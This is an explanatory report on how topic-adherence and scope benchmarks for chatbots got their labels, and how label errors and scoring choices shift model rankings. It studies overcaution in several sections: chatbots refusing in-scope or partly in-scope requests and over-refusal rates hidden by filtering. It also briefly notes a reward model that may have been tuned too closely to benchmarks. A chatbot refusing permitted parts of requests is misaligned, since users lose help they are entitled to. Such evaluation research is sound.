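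Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the whole pattern of answers instead. They collected responses from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates the probability that a model of ability θ matches the answer key:

P = floor + (ceiling − floor) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The floor allows for guessing, and the ceiling is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. For a sound item, the ceiling should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted each item with a ceiling of 1 and again with a ceiling of 0, and flagged it if the ceiling of 0 explained the responses better. In a flagged item, stronger models are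 less likely to match the key.

The method flagged 874 of the 19,164 items that remained after filtering. As a check, GPT-5.4 combined several strong models' assessments of each answer key. By that standard, 95% of the 200 top-ranked items were mislabelled, leaving aside items with no single best answer. Counting how many of the ten strongest models rejected the key did nearly as well, at 91.5%. Among all the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others, which is still about 550 of more than 18,000 items.

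Both the flags and the check rely on strong models, which is reasonable for arithmetic but riskier for scope. The strongest models may all label relaying fasting instructions as in scope for a clinic's booking assistant, but if the clinic does not want the assistant to do this, "out of scope" is the right label.

Land and Bikel traced many errors to the rules builders used to create labels. In one benchmark, the answer labeled as better on business etiquette in Japan states that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other errors came unchanged from older datasets, and some items had no single best answer.

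They also found a clear case of label errors correlating with model behaviour. Reward models, which developers use to score responses during training, agreed with the detected wrong labels in the preference benchmarks 38% of the time. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed 78% of the time. In a benchmark with 5% wrong labels, that difference alone would add two percentage points to its score. The model may have seen the benchmark data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks, but its responses are not enough to determine which.

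The ranking changes that audits report are often small but not negligible. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate images from text, compares the order of five models before and after people corrected the automated judge's errors. One pair swapped places, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.80. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recalculates two public leaderboards for coding and computer tasks after dropping faulty tasks, such as one whose test rejected a valid file layout. Scores rose on average, but the size and direction of the change varied by model, so the average change was a poor guide to the change in ranking.

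Auditors can also disagree about what counts as an error. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audits the test portion of HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot responses. Of 8,552 pairs, the method flagged 450 as suspicious, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the human choice wrong in 191 of them. After Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 also judged the pairs, at least two of the three models found an error in 118, and all three did in 38. Many of Gemini's other 153 supposed errors may be contested choices for which neither label is plainly wrong. Other models trained on human preferences tended to agree with the auditors, so the original labels lowered their scores when they chose the answers that the auditors preferred. But models with similar training may share a preference that the original assessors did not have.

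## How benchmarks of topic adherence obtained their labels

Whether disputed labels could change a scope benchmark's result depends on who assigned and checked them. No chatbot operator assigned or checked the labels in the main public benchmarks. Researchers or language models invented the banks and clinics that the chatbots supposedly serve, so the benchmark builders' procedure determines whether a contested request is labeled in scope.

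### Lists of supported requests

Older chatbots recognised a fixed list of intents, such as transferring money or checking a balance, and a request was out of scope if it matched none of them. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test for such chatbots, now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 requests that match one of 150 intents and 1,200 that match none. For example, "Create a contact labeled mom" is out of scope because the list doesn't include adding contacts, though it does include sending texts, as in "Send a text to mom saying i'm on my way".

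Crowd workers wrote the out-of-scope requests. Some were meant for one of the 150 intents but matched none of them, and others were written for prompts on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Checking the requests took expert knowledge of the intents. Only about 69% of those written for out-of-scope prompts turned out to be out of scope, so nearly a third of their labels would have been wrong without the check. In the previous section's example, having fewer than 10% of labels wrong was enough to put the worse model ahead.

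In *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, Qian, Qi and colleagues (2023) describe out-of-scope detection on IBM's platform for company chatbots. They distinguish unsupported requests within a chatbot's domain from requests about other subjects, which are usually easier to detect. To get more of the harder kind, they took datasets in which every request had an intent and treated randomly chosen intents, making up about a quarter of the training examples, as out of scope. The labels are certain even though the requests are close to the boundary. But this method requires a closed list of intents, which a written policy such as "no medical advice" does not provide.

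### Labels fixed by the generating prompt

Language models made it easy to produce requests of a chosen kind. A benchmark builder can ask a model for an off-topic request and label whatever it returns as off-topic. In this method, labelling by construction, the label is based on the builder's instruction rather than on anyone's reading of the resulting request.

Sreedhar and colleagues built *CantTalkAboutThis* mainly from text written by language models. GPT-4 Turbo invented 60 scenarios in each of nine domains and wrote a system instruction for each scenario. A model then wrote two dialogues per scenario, 1,080 in all, and five distractors per dialogue, which are user turns meant to draw the chatbot off topic. GPT-4 Turbo wrote one version of the dataset, and Mixtral, a smaller open model, wrote another.

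The researchers read 100 samples turn by turn and found that the on-topic turns followed the instructions. That check did not cover the distractors, whose quality they call complex and subjective to evaluate. A less formal review found that Mixtral often produced on-topic turns when asked for distractors. The researchers removed these turns with a classifier trained on GPT-4's distractors, so GPT-4's output influenced what counted as off-topic in both the GPT-4 and Mixtral versions.

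They also asked two experts in dialogue systems to write distractors for 20 of the banking dialogues. The synthetic test set is about banking too, so a change of domain does not explain the difference in results.

| Model | GPT-4's distractors caught | Experts' distractors caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.6% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.0% | 52.5% |
| Mixtral-Instruct | 47.3% | 5.0% |
| 43-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4's version | 99.2% | 74.7% |

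Every model did worse on the experts' distractors than on the synthetic ones, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo swapped ranks. The two sets test partly different things. GPT-4o sorted the distractors by the kind of instruction they broke. It found that 67% of the synthetic ones strayed from the permitted subject, such as a question about the history of the Federal Reserve in a banking dialogue. Only 33% of the experts' distractors strayed from the subject, while 23% broke an instruction about tone or style, which a request can do while staying on the subject.

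The experts' distractors are probably also more open to dispute. In an example from Sreedhar and colleagues, an assistant has just booked a flight to Miami. A request for a good book is plainly off-topic, but a question about the best beaches near Miami is a subtler shift, and an airline that sells package holidays might want its assistant to answer it. Sreedhar and colleagues call identifying such shifts "highly subjective", but they report no second opinion on the experts' distractors. Some of the drop in scores may therefore come from labels that another expert would reject.

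The adherence labels came from a search for key phrases, including "I am sorry" and "related to the scenario". The system instruction gave every model a standard refusal containing both phrases. The search could pass a model that apologised and then described the beaches, and fail one that steered the user back to the booking in its own words, although Sreedhar and colleagues accept such steering as correct.

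Fixed checks can also miss many violations in other settings. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering, stay within the user's limits. Fixed checks found violations in 4.4% to 32.2% of runs, depending on the model. Adding a judge that read the whole run raised the range to 13.3%–65.6%.

Labelling by construction can produce far larger datasets. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes a filter that Singapore's Government Technology Agency uses to catch off-topic requests before they reach a chatbot. The paper defines a request as off-topic if it is irrelevant to the domain or scope in the system prompt. GPT-4o wrote more than two million pairs of system prompt and user request, half on-topic and half off-topic. Human checking is optional in this method.

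On 17,201 pairs held back from training, their best classifier had a precision and a recall of 0.99, meaning that 99% of the requests it flagged were labeled off-topic and that it caught 99% of the requests labeled off-topic. This shows that a small model can learn GPT-4o's distinction almost perfectly, but it doesn't show that an operator would draw the same distinction. On pairs written by Llama 3.1, the classifier's recall fell to 0.94.

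Chua and colleagues gave GPT-4o the system prompts and instructed it to refuse off-topic requests. Of the requests it refused, 6% had on-topic labels, even though GPT-4o had generated the requests itself. Some of these refusals may be mistakes, and others may involve requests whose relevance is open to dispute, but only a person who reads the requests can tell which.

The same paper shows how reusing labels made for another purpose can distort a score. To test the filter on harmful requests, Chua and colleagues paired requests from JailbreakBench, a safety benchmark, with randomly chosen system prompts. Calculating precision requires some requests that the filter should let through, and JailbreakBench's benign requests appear to be the only candidates. But a benign request paired at random with a healthcare prompt is usually off-topic too, so correctly flagging it would lower the filter's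 measured precision.

Chua and colleagues acknowledge that real use may differ considerably from synthetic data and propose retraining on labelled requests from real users once a system is running.

### Exam questions as off-topic requests

Off-topic requests can also come from questions written for another purpose. For *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including BankHelper, which explains how to check a balance or activate a card, and CareCompanion, which helps patients prepare for medical visits. Their off-topic requests were 3,351 questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam mentioned in the previous section.

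A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, chose the off-topic questions by comparing each candidate with the system prompt of one assistant picked at random. The benchmark then used the selected questions for all 21 assistants, so the model had checked only one in 21 of the pairings between questions and assistants. A question on clinical knowledge that it had compared only with a travel assistant's prompt would also count as off-topic for CareCompanion.

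This probably caused few errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99.9% of the exam questions and answered 95% of the in-scope ones. If it treated mislabelled questions like other in-scope questions, the formula in the previous section implies that at most about 0.1% of the off-topic labels were wrong. The true share could be higher, because a model may refuse the questions that are hardest to classify.

Lei and colleagues instructed Qwen to give a relatedness score from 1 to 5 and to separate out-of-scope questions that were related to the assistant's domain from those that were not. Qwen had to label ambiguous cases as out of scope. Neither the relatedness score nor the split between the two kinds of out-of-scope question affects the benchmark's scores.

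ChatGPT-5 wrote the in-scope questions, 50 for each assistant. Three annotators read the assistant's policies and classified each question as in or out of scope. The researchers replaced questions that annotators judged out of scope and kept only those on which all three agreed.

A second set of off-topic requests consists of the same exam questions, reworded by Llama 3.3 to look like requests within the assistant's scope. Lei and colleagues label these off-topic because the underlying question is unchanged. They report that Mistral, another language model, classified the content as preserved in 98.6% of cases. However, when five models answered a set of exam questions both as originally worded and as reworded for BankHelper, they gave the same answer to both versions only 73% to 77% of the time. Either the rewording confused the models or it changed more of the questions than Mistral's check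 suggests.

Whether the reworded questions are in scope is more open to dispute. An assessor may judge each one by the exam question it contains or by the business task described around it. Lei and colleagues say that a person can easily recognise the off-topic intent, but they don't report how well people agree on these items.

They also tested shorter system prompts. Llama 3.3 refused 18% of the exam questions when given only the first of the prompt's eight paragraphs, compared with 71% when given all eight. They conclude that longer prompts can strengthen refusal. But they kept the same labels throughout, and a prompt that merely introduces the assistant may not tell it to refuse anything. Some answers counted as failures under the short prompt may have come from a reasonable reading of it.

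### Permitted and prohibited lists

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Compass*, wrote policies for eight invented organisations, each listing permitted and prohibited categories. The healthcare provider's policy permits information about clinics and appointments and prohibits diagnoses and changes of dose. Many of the prohibitions do not concern the subject of a request. For example, the carmaker's assistant must not criticise the company, and the recruitment firm's assistant must not promise anyone a job.

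Claude Sonnet 4 wrote ten plain requests for each category, then checked them in a separate step by listing every category that each request matched. The check kept a permitted request only if it matched its intended category and no prohibited one. It kept any prohibited request that matched its intended category, even if the request also matched a permitted one. The fasting question might match both appointments and medical advice. The check would have removed it if Claude had written it as a permitted request, but kept it if Claude had written it as a prohibited one, in which case a chatbot would have to refuse it.

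The policies contain 42 permitted categories, which yield 420 plain requests, and 52 prohibited categories, which yield 520. The check removed about 9% of the permitted requests, leaving 384, but less than 1% of the prohibited ones, leaving 516.

Most of the benchmark's 5,920 requests are edge cases. Of these, 2,177 are permitted by the policy but look like violations. In one, a colleague has collapsed with chest pain and the user wants the cardiac unit's phone number and the right entrance for the ambulance. The other 2,843 are prohibited and disguise what the user wants. GPT-5-mini selected which edge cases to keep.

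Three experts checked GPT-5-mini's decisions and agreed with 89.4% of those on permitted edge cases and 90.3% of those on prohibited ones. Both checks covered one organisation, the telecoms company, which supplies only 105 of the permitted and 286 of the prohibited edge cases in the final set. For the permitted cases, the experts saw GPT-5-mini's decision and justification before judging, which probably raised agreement. Choi and colleagues do not report how often the experts agreed with one another, so the roughly 10% of decisions they disagreed with could be GPT-5-mini's errors or requests on which experts themselves would disagree.

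Another experiment in the same paper indicates which labels are reliable. Three models used the same policies to sort the requests into allowed and denied. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched the benchmark's labels, averaged over the eight organisations.

| Sorting model | Plain permitted | Plain prohibited | Permitted edge cases | Prohibited edge cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
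| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 99% | 28% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 95% | 97% | 39% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 96% | 96% | 61% | 14% |

The labels of the plain requests are easy to reproduce. The edge cases were meant to mislead language models, so their low figures do not show that their labels are wrong. The low figures do mean that only people can confirm these labels, and the human check covered one organisation in eight.

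In *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026), the task is to judge whether a request is in scope. The benchmark, designed for the technology sector, contains user requests annotated for compliance with an organisation's policies and tests how well language models assess that compliance.

### Clean labels and missing boundary cases

The table compares the five main datasets by who set the scope and who checked the labels.

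| Dataset | Who set the scope | Source of the out-of-scope label | Human check of scope labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | Researchers, as a list of intents | Comparison with the list | Out-of-scope requests |
| CantTalkAboutThis | GPT-4 Turbo | Generating prompt | 100 samples of on-topic dialogue, informal review of distractors |
| Chua and colleagues | GPT-4o | Generating prompt | Optional |
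| OffTopicEval | Researchers | Qwen2.5-7B, one assistant per question | Three annotators, in-scope questions only |
| Compass | Researchers | Generating prompt, then a model's check | Three experts, edge cases of one organisation |

Labelling by construction tends to leave out borderline requests because a model asked for an off-topic request usually writes an obvious one, as GPT-4 did with its request about the Federal Reserve. Real users do ask borderline questions. Patients who ask about fasting, for example, do not first consider whether the question is administrative or medical.

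Discarding disputed items removes boundary cases more directly. Suppose 10% of candidate questions are contested, and each annotator accepts a contested question as in scope with probability 0.5 and a clear one with probability 0.98. All three annotators will accept a contested question with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, and a clear one with probability 0.98³, or 94%. Keeping only the questions that all three accept cuts the contested share from 10% to about 1.5%. Keeping those that at least two accept would cut it to about 5%.

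Filtering changes the measured rates. If a chatbot declines 2% of clear questions and 40% of contested ones, its over-refusal rate is 5.8% on the original mixture and 2.6% on the filtered one. The clinic would then measure less than half the over-refusal rate that its patients will encounter.

The discarded items also differ systematically from those kept. A second benchmark called *ScopeBench* (2026) collects cultural norms and labels each as universal or specific to a culture. Three annotators reviewed each proposed label, and the builders dropped the norm unless at least two confirmed it. This removed about one candidate in four, mostly in areas such as hospitality, respect for family and religious rules about food, where a widely shared value takes a local form. A scope test with the same rule might lose most of its questions about preparing for appointments but keep all its requests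 for poems.

In *Topic Matching in the Wild* (2026), three annotators decided whether transcribed speech matched a topic, and could answer "ambiguous". The benchmark excludes 73 pairs of utterance and topic, 45 because most annotators chose "ambiguous" and 28 because there was no majority. These are under 3% of all pairs, so excluding them can have little effect on overall scores. The reported agreement, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66, covers only the remaining 2,655 pairs and would presumably be lower with the excluded pairs included.

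Both practices have a good defence. A test should first catch clear failures, and disputed items make these harder to see. *Topic Matching in the Wild* points out that forcing annotators to choose yes or no on an ambiguous item adds noise to the answer key. Lei and colleagues argue that a model that cannot recognise an obviously off-topic request cannot be trusted with a complicated policy. Their results support starting with obvious cases, since Claude 3.5 Haiku refused only 8% of the unaltered exam questions and Llama 3.1 (8B) only 25%. An operator could reject both models for most narrow purposes without having to judge any disputed requests.

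The defence is weaker for models that pass. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 refused more than 98% of the same questions in 2025, so benchmark builders who want to compare such models have to add harder questions, which are often also harder to label.

### A ranking that depends on the reworded questions

OffTopicEval shows how much the harder items can matter. Its overall score is the harmonic mean of A, the share of in-scope questions that a model accepts, and R, the average of its refusal rates on the original and the reworded exam questions:

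score = 2AR / (A + R)

The reworded questions therefore determine half of R. The table gives the English results for the four open-weight models with the highest published scores in Lei and colleagues' main comparison. The last column, added for this report, is a recalculation from their published rates, with R taken from the original exam questions alone.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Original refused | Reworded refused | Published score | Score without reworded questions |
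|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 79.96 | 84.5 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.77 | 99.2 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.33 | 88.9 |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 95.1% | 83.7% | 27.8% | 70.30 | 89.1 |

Without the reworded questions, Mistral drops from first to fourth and goes from 2 points ahead of Qwen-3 to 15 points behind. Only seven of the 66 pairs among the 12 models change order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.79.

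Mistral's published lead over Qwen-3 also depends on how R is weighted. It holds only if the reworded questions count for more than about 45% of R, and Lei and colleagues gave them 50%.

None of this shows that the labels are wrong. If the reworded questions are off-topic, Qwen-3 missed 71% of them, which matters to an operator that expects users to disguise their requests. But Mistral also refused 27% of the in-scope questions, compared with 1% for Qwen-3. A clinic whose patients mostly ask straightforward questions would do better with Qwen-3, whether or not the clinic considers the reworded ones off-topic.

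### GPT-5's two refusal rates

A chatbot's refusal score depends heavily on the test. GPT-5 refused 98.4% of the original exam questions in OffTopicEval, but its success rate on plain prohibited requests in Compass was 13.0%. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so neither figure describes what chatbots can do now.

The most obvious difference is in the requests. An exam question on astronomy has nothing to do with a bank, whereas Compass's prohibited requests mostly concern the organisation's own business, such as how its cars compare with a competitor's. Such requests are harder to recognise as out of scope, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because three smaller models matched the labels of these requests 96% to 99% of the time.

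The benchmarks also define success differently. OffTopicEval counts refusals, while Compass requires an explicit refusal that also complies with every policy. The following breakdown of replies to plain prohibited requests is averaged over all the models Compass tested.

| | Complies with policy | Violates policy |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 25.8% | 0.7% |
| Does not refuse | 63.1% | 10.3% |

Only the replies in the top left count as successes. Most failures are replies that the judge found compliant but that contain no refusal. Choi and colleagues take these as evidence that the models did not recognise the requests as prohibited. That may often be true, but the organisation may have wanted some of these replies. Under the carmaker's system prompt, the assistant must "politely redirect" prohibited topics. In the prompt's sample answer to a question about a Tesla, the assistant declines to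 compare the cars and then describes the company's own electric model at length. A chatbot that gave only the description would comply with the policy but could count as a failure.

Choi and colleagues tested whether their definition was too strict by counting every refusal as a success, even if the reply broke a policy. The average rose only from 25.8% to 26.6%. But this relaxed the requirement to comply and kept the requirement to refuse, which excludes the 63% of replies that complied without refusing. Counting every compliant reply as a success would raise the average to 89%.

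That figure is probably too generous because the judge, GPT-5-mini, is not given the user's request. It agreed with a human annotator on 95% of overall verdicts for one organisation, but it is given only the policies and the chatbot's reply. A reply such as "Yes, by about a fifth" could reveal confidential sales figures, and the judge would be unable to detect it. The judge would also have trouble distinguishing a tactful change of subject from an ordinary answer.

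Choi and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, while Lei and colleagues used the default setting. OffTopicEval's system prompts also supply a refusal sentence. To find out how much each difference contributes, researchers could score one set of GPT-5's replies under both definitions, then change the requests and the settings one at a time.

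## Requests that are only partly in scope

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Single-Policy* that almost half of the requests in a sample of chatbot traffic fell under more than one policy. The sample contained 1,000 exchanges from the deployed chatbots of a business they call Company M. People labelled each exchange by how many of the company's policies constrained the response and whether the response was wrong.

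| Policies that applied | Exchanges | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None clearly | 183 | 4 | 2.2% |
| One | 341 | 32 | 9.4% |
| More than one | 476 | 138 | 29.0% |

Requests that fell under several policies made up 47.6% of the sample but accounted for 79.3% of the errors. If the chatbots had handled them as well as single-policy requests, they would have made about 45 errors on them instead of 138.

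The audit covers only one company, and Liu and colleagues do not report how often the labellers agreed. If the same person assigned both labels, noticing an error may have led them to look for a second policy that the response had broken. Not all 476 requests were partly in scope. Some required an identity check before the chatbot could answer, and others had to be transferred to staff.

A yes-or-no scope label doesn't fit a message that is only partly in scope, such as this one to a clinic's booking assistant: "Please move my blood test to Thursday, and will my iron tablets affect the result?" If an assessor labels the message out of scope, a chatbot that moves the appointment fails the test. If an assessor labels it in scope, a chatbot that declines only the question about tablets may count as over-refusing. Two assessors could agree about each half of the message and still choose opposite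 labels for the whole.

Some deployed systems also give each message a single label. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a chatbot for scientists who deposit protein structures in a public databank. A language model classifies each message as on-topic or off-topic before the chatbot looks anything up. The filter lets through questions about validation reports and declines job applications, so a scientist who asks about both in one message will get an answer to both or to neither.

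### From policies to a handling contract

Liu and colleagues built a test of such requests, called COPAL, for 30 invented companies with 882 policy rules between them. Language models do most of the work:

1. Break each rule into a clause with three fields: what triggers it, which part of the response it governs, and its effect. The effect can be to permit, prohibit, disclose, withhold, require a condition first, or route the user elsewhere.
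2. Combine clauses that one realistic request could trigger together and whose effects pull in different directions.
3. Write a request that triggers all the clauses in the combination and invites a particular mistake, such as refusing everything.
4. Attach a handling contract, which lists what the response must include and what it must avoid.
5. Have an automated judge check each chatbot's response against the contract.

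In one of their examples, a customer with diabetes is choosing a lunch. The company's policy lets the chatbot describe ingredients and nutrition facts but prohibits personalised medical advice. If the customer asks what is in the chicken wrap and whether it is safe for someone with diabetes, the contract would require the chatbot to give the nutrition facts and forbid it from saying whether this customer should eat the wrap.

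| Reply | Gives the facts | Avoids the advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists ingredients and carbohydrates, and suggests asking a doctor whether the wrap is suitable | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Lists the same facts and adds that the wrap is fine for the customer | Yes | No | Error |
| Declines to discuss food with someone who has a medical condition | No | Yes | Error |

Let R be the set of things the response must include, F the set it must avoid, and H the set the judge finds in it. The response is an error if it lacks something required (R ⊈ H) or contains something forbidden (F ∩ H ≠ ∅). The contract already determines which of the company's rules apply, so the judge does not have to work that out.

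The finished test has 900 requests, which follow four patterns. Liu and colleagues tested nine models on them, giving each model a system prompt containing the company's full policies.

| Pattern | What the response has to do | Share of requests | Error rates across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope restriction | Answer the permitted part and leave out the prohibited part | 40.4% | 13.2% to 46.4% |
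| Prerequisite gating | Ask for something first, such as proof of identity, then answer | 19.9% | 17.9% to 57.0% |
| Selective disclosure | Reveal some details of a record and withhold others | 19.4% | 13.1% to 50.9% |
| Workflow transfer | Pass the user to another route, such as staff, and stop | 20.2% | 17.0% to 53.3% |

Scope restriction is the pattern closest to a partly in-scope request. Across all four patterns, the models got 33.1% of responses wrong. Error rates ranged from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 18.3%. Liu and colleagues consider these rates conservative because their judge tended to miss errors. Several of the developers have since released stronger models. In most failures, the chatbot either gave both what it should have given and what it should have withheld, or withheld both.

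### Single requests and combined ones

A model might fail these requests because it cannot follow the individual policies. To test this, Liu and colleagues rewrote each combined request as several simpler ones, each governed by a single clause, and gave both versions to five models. Error rates were 2.42% to 4.15% on the simpler requests and 15.89% to 49.33% on the combined ones. Depending on the model, it failed 13.56% to 43.33% of the combined requests despite handling all the simpler versions correctly.

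Some increase in the error rate is unavoidable, since a combined request has more chances to fail. Combined requests average about 2.6 clauses, and the average error rate on a single clause was 2.98%. If the failures were independent, about 7.5% of combined requests would fail, but 31.1% did.

Length does not seem to account for the rest. The error rate was 29.25% for the shortest quarter of the combined requests and 30.65% for the longest. It was also similar for requests with two clauses (31.36%) and three (31.09%). These comparisons cover only combined requests, so they do not rule out a difference between short single requests and longer combined ones. A control with several clauses that did not interact gives stronger evidence, since models failed on only 1.33% of those requests.

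However, the size of the gap depends heavily on how COPAL writes its requests. Its instructions are to write a request that "tempts the model to satisfy one policy and miss another". Liu and colleagues also measured two models' error rates with and without parts of the procedure. The error rate was 4.03% on requests that a language model wrote from the raw policies, 10.69% on requests based on COPAL's chosen policy combinations but not aimed at a particular mistake, and 31.94% on requests from the full procedure. All of these requests had passed the same check that several policies applied.

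The paired test therefore shows that a model can follow two policies separately and fail when both apply, but it does not measure how often ordinary users will cause such failures. COPAL's 33.1% is close to the audit's 29.0%, but this similarity does not support either figure, because COPAL used requests chosen to be difficult and the audit used real traffic. The same applies to a small trial in which the public chatbots of three American cities, Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, mishandled 44 of 90 such requests.

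Clearer instructions may prevent some of these failures. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked two models three-part questions and supplied reference material that often covered only one or two of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 (8B) on 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to point out any part it did not cover. The rates dropped to 0% and 6%, though Llama now also withheld 7% of the parts it could have answered. Prohibited advice is harder to handle than missing information because the model usually knows how to give the advice. But a clinic could easily test a similar sentence, such as "If you can help with only part of a message, help with that part and say what you have left out."

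### What counts as the right response

A message that touches a prohibited subject can call for any of five responses. The clinic's assistant should give a full answer if the policy turns out to permit everything in the message, as it would if the clinic let the assistant pass on fasting instructions. It should give a partial answer to the patient with the iron tablets, moving the appointment and declining the rest. If a patient with two bookings asks to "move my test", it should ask a clarifying question. It should redirect someone who asks only about the tablets to a pharmacist or doctor. And if a patient asks it to book whichever scan the symptoms call for, it should refuse, because it cannot make the booking without first deciding which scan the patient needs, which is prohibited.

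Under COPAL's contracts, more than one of these responses to the same request can be acceptable, but a full refusal is acceptable only if the policies don't allow the chatbot to answer any part of the request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has a similar rule. A model that cannot fulfil an instruction should be open about this, follow the remaining instructions, and refuse only if there is no way to proceed.

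*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI replaced the choice between complying and refusing with three options when it trained GPT-5. The model can answer directly, give general guidance that stays within the safety policy, or refuse and suggest an alternative. The paper is about dangerous requests rather than off-topic ones, but its approach, like a handling contract, is based on judging what the response contains instead of sorting requests into two kinds.

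The best response also depends on why the chatbot should not simply comply. CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that Brahman and colleagues published in 2024, sorts these reasons into five categories, which Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, use in their own experiments:

- incomplete requests, which lack information that the model needs
- indeterminate requests, which have no settled answer
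- unsupported requests, which exceed the model's abilities
- humanising requests, which treat the model as a person with a body or a life
- unsafe requests

A chatbot should ask a question when a request is incomplete and say plainly what it cannot do when a request is unsupported. None of the five categories covers a request that is safe, clear and well within the model's abilities but outside the operator's purpose, such as asking a booking assistant for a poem. A scope test that used these categories would need a sixth for such requests.

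Researchers do not agree on what to call the responses either. The grading instructions in *ALTSTEER* (2026) count a reply that offers only an alternative to what the user wanted as a full refusal. Those in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) put it in a separate category, between providing nothing and providing part of what the user asked for. The meaning of "partial compliance" also varies. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a deliberately vague reply that never admits to leaving anything out. The 480 people in that study reacted far less negatively to such replies than to flat refusals. A clinic might still not want them, because a patient who does not realise that the tablet question went unanswered will not ask a pharmacist.

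Sorting these responses into only two categories can make the labels unstable. In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) adopted CoCoNot's broad idea of noncompliance and had a language model label 4.2 million responses as compliant or not. Their instructions define a response as noncompliant if it declines "in whole or in substantial part", and as compliant if it attempts the request "even partially". A reply that moves the appointment and declines the tablet question could meet both definitions. The model labelled the whole collection five times, and more than half of the responses it marked noncompliant in any one pass did not get that label in all five.

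The second model disagreed with the first mostly over responses stating that the supplied text did not contain the answer, so partial answers may not be the main cause of disagreement. Two people who had studied a written codebook with a rule for that case agreed on 96.7% of 150 responses, so people can apply the distinction consistently once it is defined.

### Three ways to score

COPAL counts a response as an error if it breaks any part of the contract. Graded judgments can also be reduced to pass or fail. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) have a language model grade each response from 1 to 7 for compliance with OpenAI's specification. They take the median of five grades and count a median of 6 or 7 as compliant, so a response with a median of 5 scores the same as one with a median of 1.

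A second way is to count the two failures separately, as Mohammadi does for each part of a question. One rate is the share of uncovered parts on which the model made a claim anyway, and the other is the share of covered parts it failed to answer. Reporting only one rate can be misleading. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on biology requests of varying risk. Grok 4.20 was best at refusing risky requests while answering harmless ones, but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Half of the 18 leading models also tended to hedge and then help with the riskiest requests, which counting refusals cannot reveal.

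Graded credit gives a response something for each part it gets right. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) divides 100 points equally among its criteria. A response earns a full share for each criterion it meets and, where the criterion allows, half a share for partly meeting it. It earns nothing for an omission and loses half a share for an error. One response that met one criterion, partly met three and omitted three scored 35.71.

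The choice between these schemes can affect which model scores higher. Suppose two models each receive 100 requests like the one about the blood test and the tablets. Model A handles 60 correctly and refuses the other 40 entirely. Model B handles 70 correctly and answers everything in the other 30, including the medical question. Graded credit assigns 50 points each to the permitted part and the prohibited part.

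| Scheme | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing: both parts right | 60% | 70% | B |
| Separate counts: permitted part missing | 40% | 0% | B |
| Separate counts: prohibited part given | 0% | 30% | A |
| Graded: prohibited content earns 0 of its 50 points | 80 | 85 | B |
| Graded: prohibited content loses 25 points | 80 | 77.5 | A |

The last two rows differ only in the penalty. A moves ahead once the penalty for giving medical advice exceeds a third of the points for that part, and the cancer-care scheme deducts half. The right penalty depends on how much worse the clinic thinks it is to give medical advice than to fail to move an appointment, not on any property of the models. Separate counts have the advantage of leaving that decision to the reader, though a reader who wants a single winner still has to make it.

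Some evaluators restrict partial credit instead of adjusting the penalty. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that search the web, gives partial credit only where partial success is useful to the user. It also marks some criteria as critical, and an agent that fails one loses the credit for the rest. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on editing slides, objects that this rule can give zero to an attempt that made meaningful progress. In a scope test, the rule is better suited to things the chatbot must not do than to things it leaves out. If a chatbot moves a patient's appointment but also tells the patient to stop taking a medicine, it should probably lose the credit for moving the appointment, but it should not lose that credit for failing to mention the pharmacist.

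### Whether finer scoring means more disagreement

Graded credit gives assessors another way to disagree, just as extra grades of relevance do. In *EuroExec* (2026), evaluators marked answers to business problems against checklists, choosing "yes", "partial" or "no" for each item. It was rare for one evaluator to choose "yes" and another "no" for the same item, and much of the remaining variation involved "partial".

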